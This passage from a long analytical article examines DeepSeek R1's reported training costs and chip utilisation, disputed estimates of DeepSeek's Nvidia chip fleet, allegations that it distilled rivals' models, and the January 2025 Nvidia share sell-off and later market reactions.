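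A sceptical reader could have questioned the batch size at the time. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives 8.2 million questions, and RL of this kind needs hard questions with answers that a program can check. The February 2024 project from which Epoch AI took its numbers had 144,000 questions, and reusing a set of that size would have meant giving the model each question about 57 times. DeepSeek might have collected many more questions, so this did not prove that the batch was smaller, but it was a reason to consider numbers well below Epoch AI's alternative of 512.

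Epoch AI did better on the smaller items. It guessed that the fine-tuning examples contained 6.4 billion tokens, when they actually contained 4.3 billion, and that training on them cost next to nothing. It also supposed that the second phase of RL might have used as much compute as the first, which was 101,000 GPU-hours, but the second phase used 41,000.

SemiAnalysis did worse on the part of its claim that can be checked against the disclosure. Patel and colleagues had identified generating the fine-tuning data as a large hidden expense, but it was the cheapest item, at $10,000. The chips in these runs were a quarter of a cluster that DeepSeek had already described in public, so publishing the figure in January would have made DeepSeek look more frugal without revealing a larger fleet. But the use of 512 chips in one project doesn't show how many others the company had, and Patel and colleagues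 may still have been right about those.

### Why the chips did so little arithmetic

The 2% utilisation more likely results from how RL for reasoning works than from a fault or an error in the hours. Patel and AJ explain that RL consists mostly of generating answers, which chips do much less efficiently than reading text.

In pretraining, a chip loads a block of parameters from memory and applies it to thousands of tokens at once. When a model generates text, it adds one token at a time to each answer, so the chip has to reload the same parameters for every new token and may apply them to only a handful of answers each time. The chip therefore spends most of its time loading parameters. A mixture-of-experts model makes this worse. V3 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so the average expert processes only one token in 32.

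DeepSeek's figures suggest that each chip had few answers to work on. The system produced answers in rounds of 8,192, or 16 for every chip in the cluster, and used each round for 16 updates to the model. A run of 10,400 updates took 198 hours, so each of its 650 rounds lasted about 18 minutes. At the 50 tokens a second that Epoch AI took from the public service, an answer of the maximum length, 32,768 tokens, would take 11 minutes to write, or 22 after DeepSeek doubled the limit. The next updates could not begin until the slowest answers were done, and by then most of the others would have finished, leaving their chips with little work.

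DeepSeek evidently knew about the problem. The revised paper describes making extra copies of the busiest experts and guessing several tokens ahead to shorten the wait for the longest answers. It also describes clearing each model from the chips' memory after its part of the round, which added to the time the chips spent not training. This doesn't prove that utilisation was 2%, but it makes a figure near that unsurprising. Such low utilisation would also explain why Epoch AI's estimate of the run's length was so close. Epoch AI expected 7 to 8 days, and the run took 198 hours, a little over 8 days, on far fewer chips than it had assumed.

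### What nobody outside has checked

The $294,000 is DeepSeek's own figure. Outsiders can calculate that the reported chip-hours were enough for the training computation many times over. The same check was useful for V3 because developers had a fair idea of what utilisation to expect in pretraining. They had little to compare with for RL on a model of this size, so a reader could not tell whether the true hours were, say, three times the reported ones. Utilisation would then have been 0.6%, which is low but not obviously impossible. The time per round is a somewhat better check, since it agrees with the known speed of DeepSeek's service, but it tests only the length of the run, not the number of chips.

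Peer review did not fill this gap. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, DeepSeek let outside scientists examine its models, but the models contain no record of the hours spent training them. Scientific American reported that the reviewers' comments led DeepSeek to clarify technical details, including the kinds of training data it had used, and to describe the model in less human terms. Its article mentions no inspection of the company's computing records. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post by an AI governance researcher who had published a critical review of the study, called for independent auditing of such work, though it mainly criticized the training data.

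Some numbers in the revised paper also do not obviously fit together. DeepSeek says that R1-Zero's 10,400 steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the training questions. At 32 questions a step, that implies a set of about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 in the four subjects that DeepSeek could mark by rule. R1-Zero may have used a larger set than the one listed. If the 80,000 and the 1.6 passes are both right, the model wrote about 2 million answers instead of 5.3 million and the utilisation was below 1%, but the bill would be the same.

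The $294,000 leaves out V3. It also leaves out DeepSeek's first trial of the method, on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, for which DeepSeek gave no hours. The table has no entry for failed runs, for the people who rewrote and checked examples of reasoning, or for the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output and released with it. At OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of the computing behind them. If the same was true of R1, the whole effort would have used between $1.3 million and $3.1 million of chip time, not counting V3. But those percentages cover entire companies over a year, and R1 was DeepSeek's first full reasoning model, so it may well have needed more trial and error than this estimate allows for.

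## How many chips did DeepSeek have, and did it learn from rivals' models?

DeepSeek has never published its total number of chips. Its papers report that 2,048 H800s trained V3 and 512 trained R1, and outsiders can check those figures against the arithmetic of the runs. In January 2025, estimates of the total ranged from about 13,000 to 50,000 chips. OpenAI also suspected DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models, which GPU-hour figures would not reveal.

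### Where the figure of 50,000 came from

In January 2025, Alexandr Wang told CNBC that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s", which it could not discuss because of the export controls. Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that sells training data to AI developers. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, replied "Obviously" on social media. Neither man offered evidence, and Sherwood News' *The trillion dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* described most of the industry's suspicion as speculation.

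In November 2024, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis wrote in a post that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 Hopper chips. Thompson guessed in his Stratechery article of 27 January that Wang had this post in mind. If so, Wang had taken a claim about the whole Hopper generation as a claim about the H100, its best-known chip. Amodei made the same mistake in interviews. He corrected it in a footnote to his essay, where he wrote that the reports described a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s, and that the correction "doesn't change the situation much".

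Which chips DeepSeek had matters a good deal legally, because Nvidia had openly sold the H800 and the H20 to China, but never the H100. According to the breakdown that Patel and colleagues published on 31 January, DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. If the total of 50,000 is right, the other 30,000 or so were H20s. Nvidia had made more than a million chips for China in the previous nine months, so DeepSeek could have bought 30,000 without attracting much notice. But the article also mentions orders for "many more" H20s, and it is unclear how many had arrived.

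The correction also reduces the computing power. By Nvidia's specifications, an H20 does 16-bit arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, while an H800 matches the H100. The fleet that SemiAnalysis described was therefore equal to

10,000 + 10,000 + 0.15 × 30,000 = 24,500 H100s

Wang overstated DeepSeek's computing power about twofold and its number of H100s fivefold. The H20 runs finished models better than its computing power alone would indicate, because it has faster memory than the H100.

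Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. Amodei guessed that 50,000 Hopper chips had cost about $1 billion. These estimates are compatible, since a server contains much more than its AI chips. Neither is independent evidence of the fleet's size, because Amodei multiplied the reported number of chips by a price, and SemiAnalysis probably did something similar.

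SemiAnalysis "believed" that DeepSeek had access to 50,000 chips but was "confident" only that the company had spent more than $500 million on chips. The Financial Times put the lower figure in a headline, as Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips* shows. At $32,000 per chip ($1.6 billion divided by 50,000), $500 million would buy about 16,000 chips, so the claim SemiAnalysis was confident in would hold even if DeepSeek had only a third of the 50,000.

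### What others said DeepSeek had

On 26 January 2025 the venture capital firm Shixiang held a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek for dozens of researchers and investors in China. The participants said that the figure of 50,000 chips was "definitely not reality". Based on public information, they thought DeepSeek had 10,000 old A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s bought before the ban. ChinaTalk translated a summary of the discussion two days later in *DeepSeek: The View from China*.

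This source is weaker than it may seem. The summary includes a complaint about the lack of good information on DeepSeek, so the participants were mostly outsiders too. They also reasoned that DeepSeek must have few chips because it took compliance seriously, which assumes the point in dispute. If DeepSeek had only 3,000 H800s, V3's final training run would have used two-thirds of them for nearly two months. That is possible for a company that, in the participants' view, had put everything into a single goal.

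American officials made stronger claims with less detail. In April 2025 the US House Select Committee on China reported that DeepSeek apparently relied on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were then under export restrictions. That description could include chips DeepSeek bought legally, because the H800 and the H20 were both restricted by mid-April but had been legal for it to buy before the rules changed.

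In June a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official would not say whether it had succeeded. Three other people familiar with the matter told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s bought after the ban, but far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify the number. NDTV reprinted the story as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

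Nvidia answered that its review indicated DeepSeek "used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". This describes the chips DeepSeek used, so it leaves open whether DeepSeek also had H100s that it used for something else.

In September 2025, DeepSeek wrote in the supplement to its Nature paper that it had used A100s to prepare for the R1 experiments with a smaller model. Reuters, in a story carried by CTV News, called this the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s. But the DeepSeekMoE paper had already described experiments on A100 clusters in January 2024, and High-Flyer had reportedly bought its 10,000 A100s before any export controls existed. DeepSeek didn't say in the supplement how many A100s it had.

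Better evidence about the chips behind R1 came from John Moolenaar, a critic of Nvidia and the Republican who chairs the House committee. In January 2026 he wrote to the US commerce secretary about records that the committee had obtained from Nvidia. Nellis (2026), in *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, reported that the records showed Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reported that the letter attributed R1's performance to what Nvidia called "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for the H800. The letter therefore supported DeepSeek's statement that it had trained R1 on H800s, which Moolenaar had no obvious reason to do, since he wanted to show that Nvidia had helped a Chinese company too much.

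The table sets out the main claims and the interests of the people who made them.

| Who and when | What they claimed | Evidence offered | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, January 2025 | About 50,000 H100s | None | Sold data to DeepSeek's American rivals |
| Shixiang participants, January 2025 | 10,000 A100s, perhaps 3,000 H800s | Public information | Invested or worked in Chinese AI |
| Amodei, January 2025 | 50,000 Hopper chips, as reported | SemiAnalysis's estimate | Ran a rival company and favoured export controls |
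| Patel and colleagues, January 2025 | About 50,000 Hopper chips, including 10,000 H100s | Own research, with the details for paying clients | Sold chip research to investors |
| House committee, April 2025 | Tens of thousands of restricted chips | Largely published reports | Wanted tighter controls |
| US official, June 2025 | "Large volumes" of H100s | None made public | Worked for the government that enforces the controls |
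| Three Reuters sources, June 2025 | H100s, but far fewer than 50,000 | Unnamed | Unknown |
| Nvidia, June 2025 | DeepSeek used lawful H800s | Internal review | Would face scrutiny if its chips had leaked |
| DeepSeek, 2024 and 2025 | H800s for V3 and R1, A100s for early tests | Its own papers | Risked US sanctions if it admitted to H100s |

Most of these claims can be true together. DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on H800s, kept its old A100s for smaller experiments and also had several thousand H100s. The direct disagreement is over whether it had any H100s. SemiAnalysis, the official and Reuters' three sources thought it did, and the Shixiang participants thought it did not. The balance of evidence favours its having some, though everyone who reported them was either unnamed or did not publish the underlying evidence. Only Wang's claim of 50,000 H100s has little left to support it.

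DeepSeek could have had access to H100s legally. Amodei wrote that any H100s DeepSeek had "must have been smuggled", which is true of chips inside China. But according to the NDTV story, Chinese companies could still legally use such chips over the internet, in data centres in countries without restrictions. Both SemiAnalysis and the State Department official spoke of "access", which could mean renting or owning.

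### Why a fleet is harder to infer than a run

Outsiders could check V3's reported GPU hours against the computation needed to train it. They could not check the size of DeepSeek's chip fleet this way, because chips that sat idle, served users or worked on failed ideas leave no trace in a released model.

The released models do give a rough minimum. If V3's final run made up 9.6% to 22.6% of DeepSeek's research computing, as at the companies that Denain and Wu compared, the total came to between 12 and 29 million GPU-hours. One chip running all year provides 8,760, so

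12.3 million ÷ 8,760 ≈ 1,400 chips, and 29 million ÷ 8,760 ≈ 3,300 chips

This leaves out the chat service, R1 and DeepSeek's other 2024 models. Even if the true figure was several times higher, 10,000 A100s and a few thousand H800s could have covered much of it. So could 50,000 Hopper chips, with most of them used for other work. V3 and R1 are therefore compatible with every estimate in the table.

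Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading, and that the two companies kept them at more than one site. A perfect count of the chips would therefore have overstated what DeepSeek's researchers could use, and a satellite picture or electricity bill for one building would have missed the chips kept elsewhere. The same article reported that DeepSeek's job advertisements boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without limits on use. Recruiters have reason to exaggerate, and they could have been counting the A100s and High-Flyer's chips as well.

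Counting sales instead of chips does not help much, because Nvidia's customers often resell the chips. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. A later case, which has no known connection to DeepSeek, shows how hard it can be to trace a buyer. In November 2026 Bloomberg journalists found a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips at a Shanghai data centre through its serial number, which was listed in a bank's filings because a Chinese company had pledged the rack as collateral for a loan. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, which would not say who had bought the rack. Such equipment often passes through several distributors before anyone installs it.

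Amodei argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. A Hopper fleet of the disputed size cost roughly $1 billion, so by his reasoning outsiders could have missed it.

### The newer chips

Since late 2025 the argument has moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Nvidia has always needed a licence to ship these chips to China. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled ones to develop its next model. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the report cited unnamed sources and said the chips went into data centres in countries that allowed the sale, passed inspection there, and were then shipped to China in pieces.

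PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) put the number of allegedly smuggled chips at 2,000 to 2,300. It also reported that DeepSeek denied the claim and said it was using H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. Nvidia called that kind of smuggling "far-fetched". The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* suggested that DeepSeek wanted Blackwell chips because they have circuits that speed up sparse attention, a method that saves computation by comparing each token with only some of the earlier ones.

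In February 2026 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not say how the government knew, but expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of the chips before release.

DeepSeek released V4 that spring, and in November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published evidence that anyone could examine. His report, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, relies on the numbers that fill a model before training. Software generates these starting values from a single number called a seed, and the chip splits the job among its computing units. Because chips have different numbers of units, the arrangement of the values depends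 on the chip as well as the seed. Training overwrites almost all the starting values, but a few survive, for example in the rows for tokens that never appeared in the training text. DePue searched for the combination of seed and chip that would reproduce the surviving values.

For the smaller version of V4, DePue selected 469 surviving rows. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of them exactly, while an H100 reproduced none. He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was correct for all of them, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

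The study also tested V3, the model R1 was built on. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values, and a B300 did not. This is the first outside check of the hardware behind V3, and it fits DeepSeek's account that it used Hopper chips. It can't settle the argument about H100s, though, because a test based on computing units probably can't distinguish an H100 from an H800, which has the same computing power but different links to other chips.

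The match for V4 shows which kind of chip created the starting values. DePue infers that Blackwells also did the training, which is likely, but a company could create the starting values on one machine and train the model on another. The estimate of about 3,000 Blackwells for the larger version of V4 depends on that inference and on assumptions about training time and efficiency, and DePue's group has said it is not confident in its chip counts. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* emphasised that the study does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules, since DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked his results, but he did not name them, and both companies compete with DeepSeek. According to Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA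 Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, no outside group had fully repeated the hardware tests by mid-November.

This weakens DeepSeek's December 2025 denial, unless DeepSeek trained V4 on other chips or the denial referred to a different model. It does not change the evidence about R1.

### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's models?

At the end of January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish that evidence. Patel and colleagues thought that some of DeepSeek's training data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, a practice OpenAI's terms of service prohibit. Amodei took no position on the reports and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the purposes of his essay.

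Distillation could have happened at two stages. The text used to pretrain V3 might have included answers written by ChatGPT, or DeepSeek might have collected a rival model's reasoning and trained R1 to imitate it. The first almost certainly happened to some degree, because by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers. In December 2024, users noticed that V3 sometimes said it was ChatGPT, which could be explained by either deliberate training on OpenAI's outputs or an ordinary web crawl.

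The second possibility would matter much more for R1, and the public evidence on it is against OpenAI's suspicion. R1-Zero learned to reason through RL alone, with no worked examples to imitate. Amodei also pointed out that o1 displayed only its final answer, so an ordinary customer had nothing like R1's long reasoning to copy.

OpenAI later made a more specific accusation, telling the House committee for its April 2025 report that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract reasoning from its models. If true, this would answer the objection that OpenAI's models hid their reasoning. The committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation. But OpenAI did not publish the account records, and even proof of extraction would not show that DeepSeek had used the reasoning to train R1.

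DeepSeek gave its fullest reply during peer review at Nature. According to Scientific American, it told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's pretraining text came from the web and so would have included any AI-generated writing there. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he could not be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to replicate the work suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. Those attempts do not rule out that DeepSeek used such examples.

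Cost is a poor argument for or against the claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on OpenAI's output. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 examples containing 4.3 billion tokens. At o1's price of $60 per million, buying that much text from OpenAI would have cost $258,000, against the $10,000 DeepSeek reported for generating its own. Copying would have saved time and experiments more than money. A few thousand good examples might have been enough for that, and so small a purchase would be hard for outsiders to detect.

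In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. The *'DeepSeek' directory* on the writer Gwern's website lists Anthropic's report, with totals of more than 16 million conversations from more than 24,000 fake accounts. Those totals are for all three companies combined, not DeepSeek alone. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and like OpenAI it based its case on account records that outsiders cannot inspect. The accusation makes it easier to believe that DeepSeek would distil a rival's model, but it concerns Claude and came thirteen months after R1, so it is not evidence that R1 was distilled from OpenAI's models.

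## Why did the stock market react a week after the release?

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and investors attributed the fall to facts that were already public. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost on 26 December and released R1 on 20 January. Share prices are supposed to reflect public information quickly, because anyone who trades on it early makes money. American markets were closed on 20 January for a public holiday, but investors still had four full trading days to react to R1 and a month to react to the cost figure.

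### What fell and what did not

Nvidia's shares closed at $118.42, down $24.20 from Friday, as Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025), in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, reported for Reuters. They put the loss at $593 billion, while Mok gives $589 billion, probably because of a different share count. Either figure is more than double the previous one-day record, which Nvidia had set the September before. These were some of the closing moves:

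| Company | Main role in AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vertiv | Builds data-centre infrastructure | −29.9% |
| Vistra | Sells electricity | −28.3% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | Designs chips | −17.0% |
| Oracle | Backs and builds data centres | −13.8% |
| Alphabet | Develops models, buys and designs chips | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, sells AI services | −2.1% |
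| Amazon | Buys chips, sells AI services | +0.2% |
| Meta | Develops models, buys chips | +1.9% |

The fall of more than 19% that Fortune reported for Broadcom was probably from earlier in the day.

The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell only 1.5%. Investors mostly sold shares in companies that supply data centres, and sold few in those suppliers' biggest customers. They seem to have been betting that AI would need less hardware rather than panicking about AI in general. Thompson grouped the companies similarly in Stratechery that day. He named Meta as the biggest winner from cheaper AI and thought Alphabet's Google was probably worse off.

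Zhao tested this pattern with an event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return that a statistical model predicts. The difference is called the abnormal return. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, a preliminary working paper, used a standard model:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market + s × size + h × value)

"Market" is the return of the whole market, "size" is the difference in return between small and large companies, and "value" is the difference between cheap and expensive ones. The other letters describe how each share usually responds. Zhao added up the abnormal returns for the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and counted how often each company had mentioned generative AI in its earnings calls during 2023 and 2024. Companies that had mentioned it gained about 1.2% more than those that had not, which Zhao valued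 at roughly $200 billion across 733 companies. AI providers and their hardware suppliers, which Zhao studied separately, returned 4.6% less than the model predicted.

The six days also included the first week of Donald Trump's second term and a huge data-centre announcement. Zhao's results held up in a three-day window, and a placebo test that counted mentions of tariffs instead of AI found no effect. But Zhao ended both windows on the day public interest peaked, which nobody could have known in advance.

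Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% on 28 January to about $129, still almost 10% below Friday's close. Nukta's *US tech shares recover some losses from steep DeepSeek selloff* (2025) attributed the rebound to investors looking for bargains.

### Which explanation fits the dates?

Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that he suspected R1 drew so much attention largely because it was the first model to let users read its reasoning. But DeepSeek's own preview had shown its reasoning since November, and few people outside the field had noticed. The visible reasoning may explain why people who tried R1 talked about it, but not why investors sold on 27 January.

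The Stargate announcement came closer to the market's reaction. On 21 January Trump presented a private plan to invest what he said would be $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and AI shares rallied sharply the next day. A training run that cost under $6 million was a striking contrast, although that figure covered chip rental and Stargate's covered years of planned construction. On the 27th, two of Stargate's backers, Oracle and the Japanese company SoftBank, fell 13.8% and 8.3%.

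However, Stargate cannot account for most of Nvidia's loss. Carew and colleagues reported that Nvidia's shares were down 11.8% for the year after the fall, which means they had started the year at about $134. By the Friday they had risen about $8, to $142.62. Even if Stargate had caused that entire gain, losing it would explain only a third of Monday's $24 fall.

The cost figure had been public for a month, but R1 made it more alarming. In December, the $5.6 million was the figure for V3, a chat model about as good as the seven-month-old GPT-4o. After 20 January, people applied it to R1, which nearly matched OpenAI's best public model. The Reuters story on the sell-off gave the figure as "less than $6 million" without DeepSeek's caveat that it covered only the final run. It also dated V3 to 10 January, which made the figure seem more recent than it was. The final runs for V3 and R1 together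 cost about $5.9 million, so people who applied the figure to R1 were nearly right by accident, unless they took it for the total development cost.

The popularity of DeepSeek's app is the best available explanation for the date. According to Zhao, it became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, hours before trading began in Asia. The ranking was easy to understand, even for investors who could not judge a mathematics benchmark. On the same Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025), published early on Monday, described buzz building over the weekend about a cost-effective model that ran on less advanced chips. Stock markets were closed over the weekend, so price changes that might otherwise have been gradual all came on Monday.

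Zhao found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day R1 came out, rose steadily for a week and peaked on 28 January, the day after the crash. The fall in share prices must therefore have caused some of the attention that people later used to explain it. Selling may also have caused more selling. A trading executive told Reuters that volatility would lead banks to adjust their risk management and perhaps hold fewer shares.

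A study of the social network Bluesky, *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), reports immediate interest among machine-learning specialists and a public peak a week later. It is not independent evidence of a delay, because it took 27 January as the peak based on the DeepSeek app's ranking, the market fall and the press coverage, not on the posts it had collected.

A cheap reasoning model was evidently not enough by itself to cause a crash. Patel and colleagues pointed out that Google had released one, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1. It was cheaper than R1 and did better on the three benchmarks Google had published results for. They blamed Google's marketing and the user experience for the lack of excitement about it, and also thought R1 had benefited from being "a Chinese surprise".

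Several of these causes probably combined. R1 made the old cost figure seem threatening, Stargate had just raised expectations of spending, and the app brought the story to people who did not read technical papers. The selling then drew more attention to the story. Because these events all happened within a week, their separate effects cannot be measured from the sources.

### Were investors late, or wrong?

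Investors may have been wrong both to overlook public facts for a month and to conclude from them that companies would buy fewer chips.

Some of the delay was reasonable, because the benchmark scores published on 20 January were DeepSeek's own and outsiders needed a few days to test the model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that prices moved after data on the model's adoption and outside analyses had circulated. Taboga, an economist at the Italian central bank, compares Friday's and Monday's closing prices without adjusting for anything else, and warns that the comparison doesn't measure how much of the fall in prices R1 caused.

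Testing R1 cannot explain why V3's cost had so little effect on investors. DeepSeek released V3 the day after Christmas, when many investors were presumably away, but they were back by January.

Investors cannot be fully blamed both for ignoring V3 in December and for selling Nvidia shares on 27 January. If V3's low cost meant that Nvidia would sell fewer chips, the shares should have fallen in December, and investors were a month late. If it did not, Nvidia's shareholders were right to ignore V3, even if they did so because they had never heard of DeepSeek, and their mistake was selling in January.

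### Does cheaper training mean fewer chips?

According to an analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Tech Stocks Slide on Chinese AI Disruption*, investors had backed the AI supply chain because more spending had led to better models. The argument for selling was that if a company could now get a comparable model for much less money, it might not need to spend as much. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at an American wealth manager, told Reuters that this could reduce demand for chips, power stations and large data centres.

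The usual reply was the Jevons paradox, that greater efficiency can raise total use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, posted late at night that AI use would "skyrocket" as it became cheaper. Whether that helps chipmakers depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose developers need f times less computing for each answer and cut their prices by the same factor. If e is the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use responds to price, then

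new demand for computing ÷ old demand = f^(e − 1)

If the computing needed per answer falls tenfold and e is 0.5, use grows about 3.2 times and total demand for computing falls by about two-thirds. If e is 1, total demand does not change. If e is 1.5, use grows about 32 times and total demand more than triples. Jacobsen's worry requires e to be below 1, while Nadella's optimism requires it to be above 1. Neither offered a measurement of e, and Nadella's company sells AI services.

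Amodei wrote that when training becomes more efficient, companies put the entire saving into smarter models, because smarter models are worth so much to them. He called Nvidia's fall "baffling". Amodei had a stake in the export controls, but people could check his argument against the past. Patel and colleagues reported that the price of running a model of GPT-3's quality had fallen 1,200-fold. Over 2023 and 2024, while such prices were falling, Nvidia's shares rose about ninefold. Investors could have known this on 27 January, so it is better evidence against the sell-off than anything that happened later.

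Thompson agreed that lower prices should increase use, and added that reasoning models improve by using more computing. But he also saw a danger to Nvidia that the Jevons paradox does not address. DeepSeek had achieved excellent results on weaker chips through careful engineering, which showed that buying more of Nvidia's best hardware was not the only way to improve. Customers might also run their models on specialised chips or on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. Total demand for computing could then grow while Nvidia's share of it shrank.

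DeepSeek's app runs on a phone, but the model behind it runs on servers full of AI chips. One defence of Nvidia overlooked this. Daniel Morgan, a portfolio manager whose firm owned nearly a million Nvidia shares, called the sell-off an overreaction because he said DeepSeek's model was for phones and personal computers, not data centres.

A fall of 17% did not require investors to expect lower sales soon. Nvidia had been trading at 56 times its earnings, so most of its value depended on profits many years away. In the simplest valuation formula,

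price ÷ earnings = 1 ÷ (required return − long-run growth)

A ratio of 56 implies a gap of about 1.8 percentage points between the two rates. After the fall, the ratio was about 46.5, which implies a gap of about 2.15 points. Lowering the expected long-run growth rate by less than 0.4 points a year would therefore account for the whole loss. The formula is too simple for a company growing as fast as Nvidia, but it shows how slightly lower expectations for growth in the distant future could reduce its market value by nearly $600 billion in a day.

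### What happened to demand afterwards

Early evidence came on 31 January, when Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek's models had already increased demand enough to affect the prices of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Their subtitle described H100 prices as "soaring". This was useful evidence for the argument because chip rental prices respond much faster than a manufacturer's sales. However, it covered only a few days in which everyone wanted to try R1, and SemiAnalysis sold the detailed analysis to subscribers. Patel and colleagues also thought the Jevons paradox was "overhyped", though closer to reality than the fear of a glut.

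AI use grew rapidly after R1 came out. Taboga estimated that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many models, rose about 109-fold, from 0.53 trillion tokens at the time of the release to 58 trillion in July 2026. Traffic to closed models from four leading American developers grew about 39-fold, even though their share fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter probably gained customers over that time, so its traffic may have grown faster than AI use in general.

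Nvidia's revenue also kept growing after the $44.1 billion quarter that followed R1. It reached $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026 and $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, more than twice the $57 billion of a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Anyone who sold in January 2025 because they expected chip sales to fall over the next two years was wrong.

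The fall may have been rational even though the boom continued, because a share price reflects several possible futures and only one of them happens. As a made-up example, suppose a share was worth $150 if the AI boom continued and $50 if cheap models caused a glut of chips. At $142.62, investors would have been giving the glut a chance of about 7%. At $118.42, they would have been giving it about 32%. They would still have thought the boom twice as likely as the glut, so the boom that followed would not show that they had been unreasonable. A critic would have to argue that DeepSeek's release did not justify raising the chance from 7% to 32%. The earlier record of falling prices and rising chip sales supports that argument, but Thompson's point about rival chips weakens it.

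We also cannot tell from revenue what would have happened without R1. Companies may have bought more chips because cheaper models attracted more users, as the Jevons paradox predicts. They may also have been competing to train larger models, or needed more chips because newer kinds of AI use many more tokens per task, which Taboga names as one of the causes. Nvidia's sales might even have been higher if models had not become so efficient.

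### The calm over V4 and the fall over Kimi K3

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on a Friday in April 2026, and investors barely reacted. The following Monday, the chip-heavy stock markets of South Korea and Taiwan reached new highs. In a report carried by BusinessWorld, Reuters attributed the 2025 crash to a combination of very high American share prices, a belief that a few companies would keep dominating AI, and strong results from a startup that few investors knew. Reuters said these conditions had gone. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that investors now expected new competitors and that share prices reflected this.

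V4 was also a less impressive release. It ranked among the leading open-weight models on one widely used index but did not clearly beat its rivals. Chinese competitors such as Kimi and Qwen had also been catching up with DeepSeek. Investors may have stayed calm because they had learned to expect Chinese models, or because this one gave them little to worry about. The V4 release doesn't show which explanation is right.

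Another Chinese release three months later provided a better test. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, and shares fell almost immediately. Taiwan's main index closed down more than 6% the next day and Japanese markets fell 4% (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026, *Nasdaq sinks 2%, Asian stocks drop on concerns over Chinese AI advances*). The S&P 500 lost 1.5% between 15 and 17 July, the same as on the day of the DeepSeek crash. Su's claim that share prices already reflected new competitors was therefore too strong.

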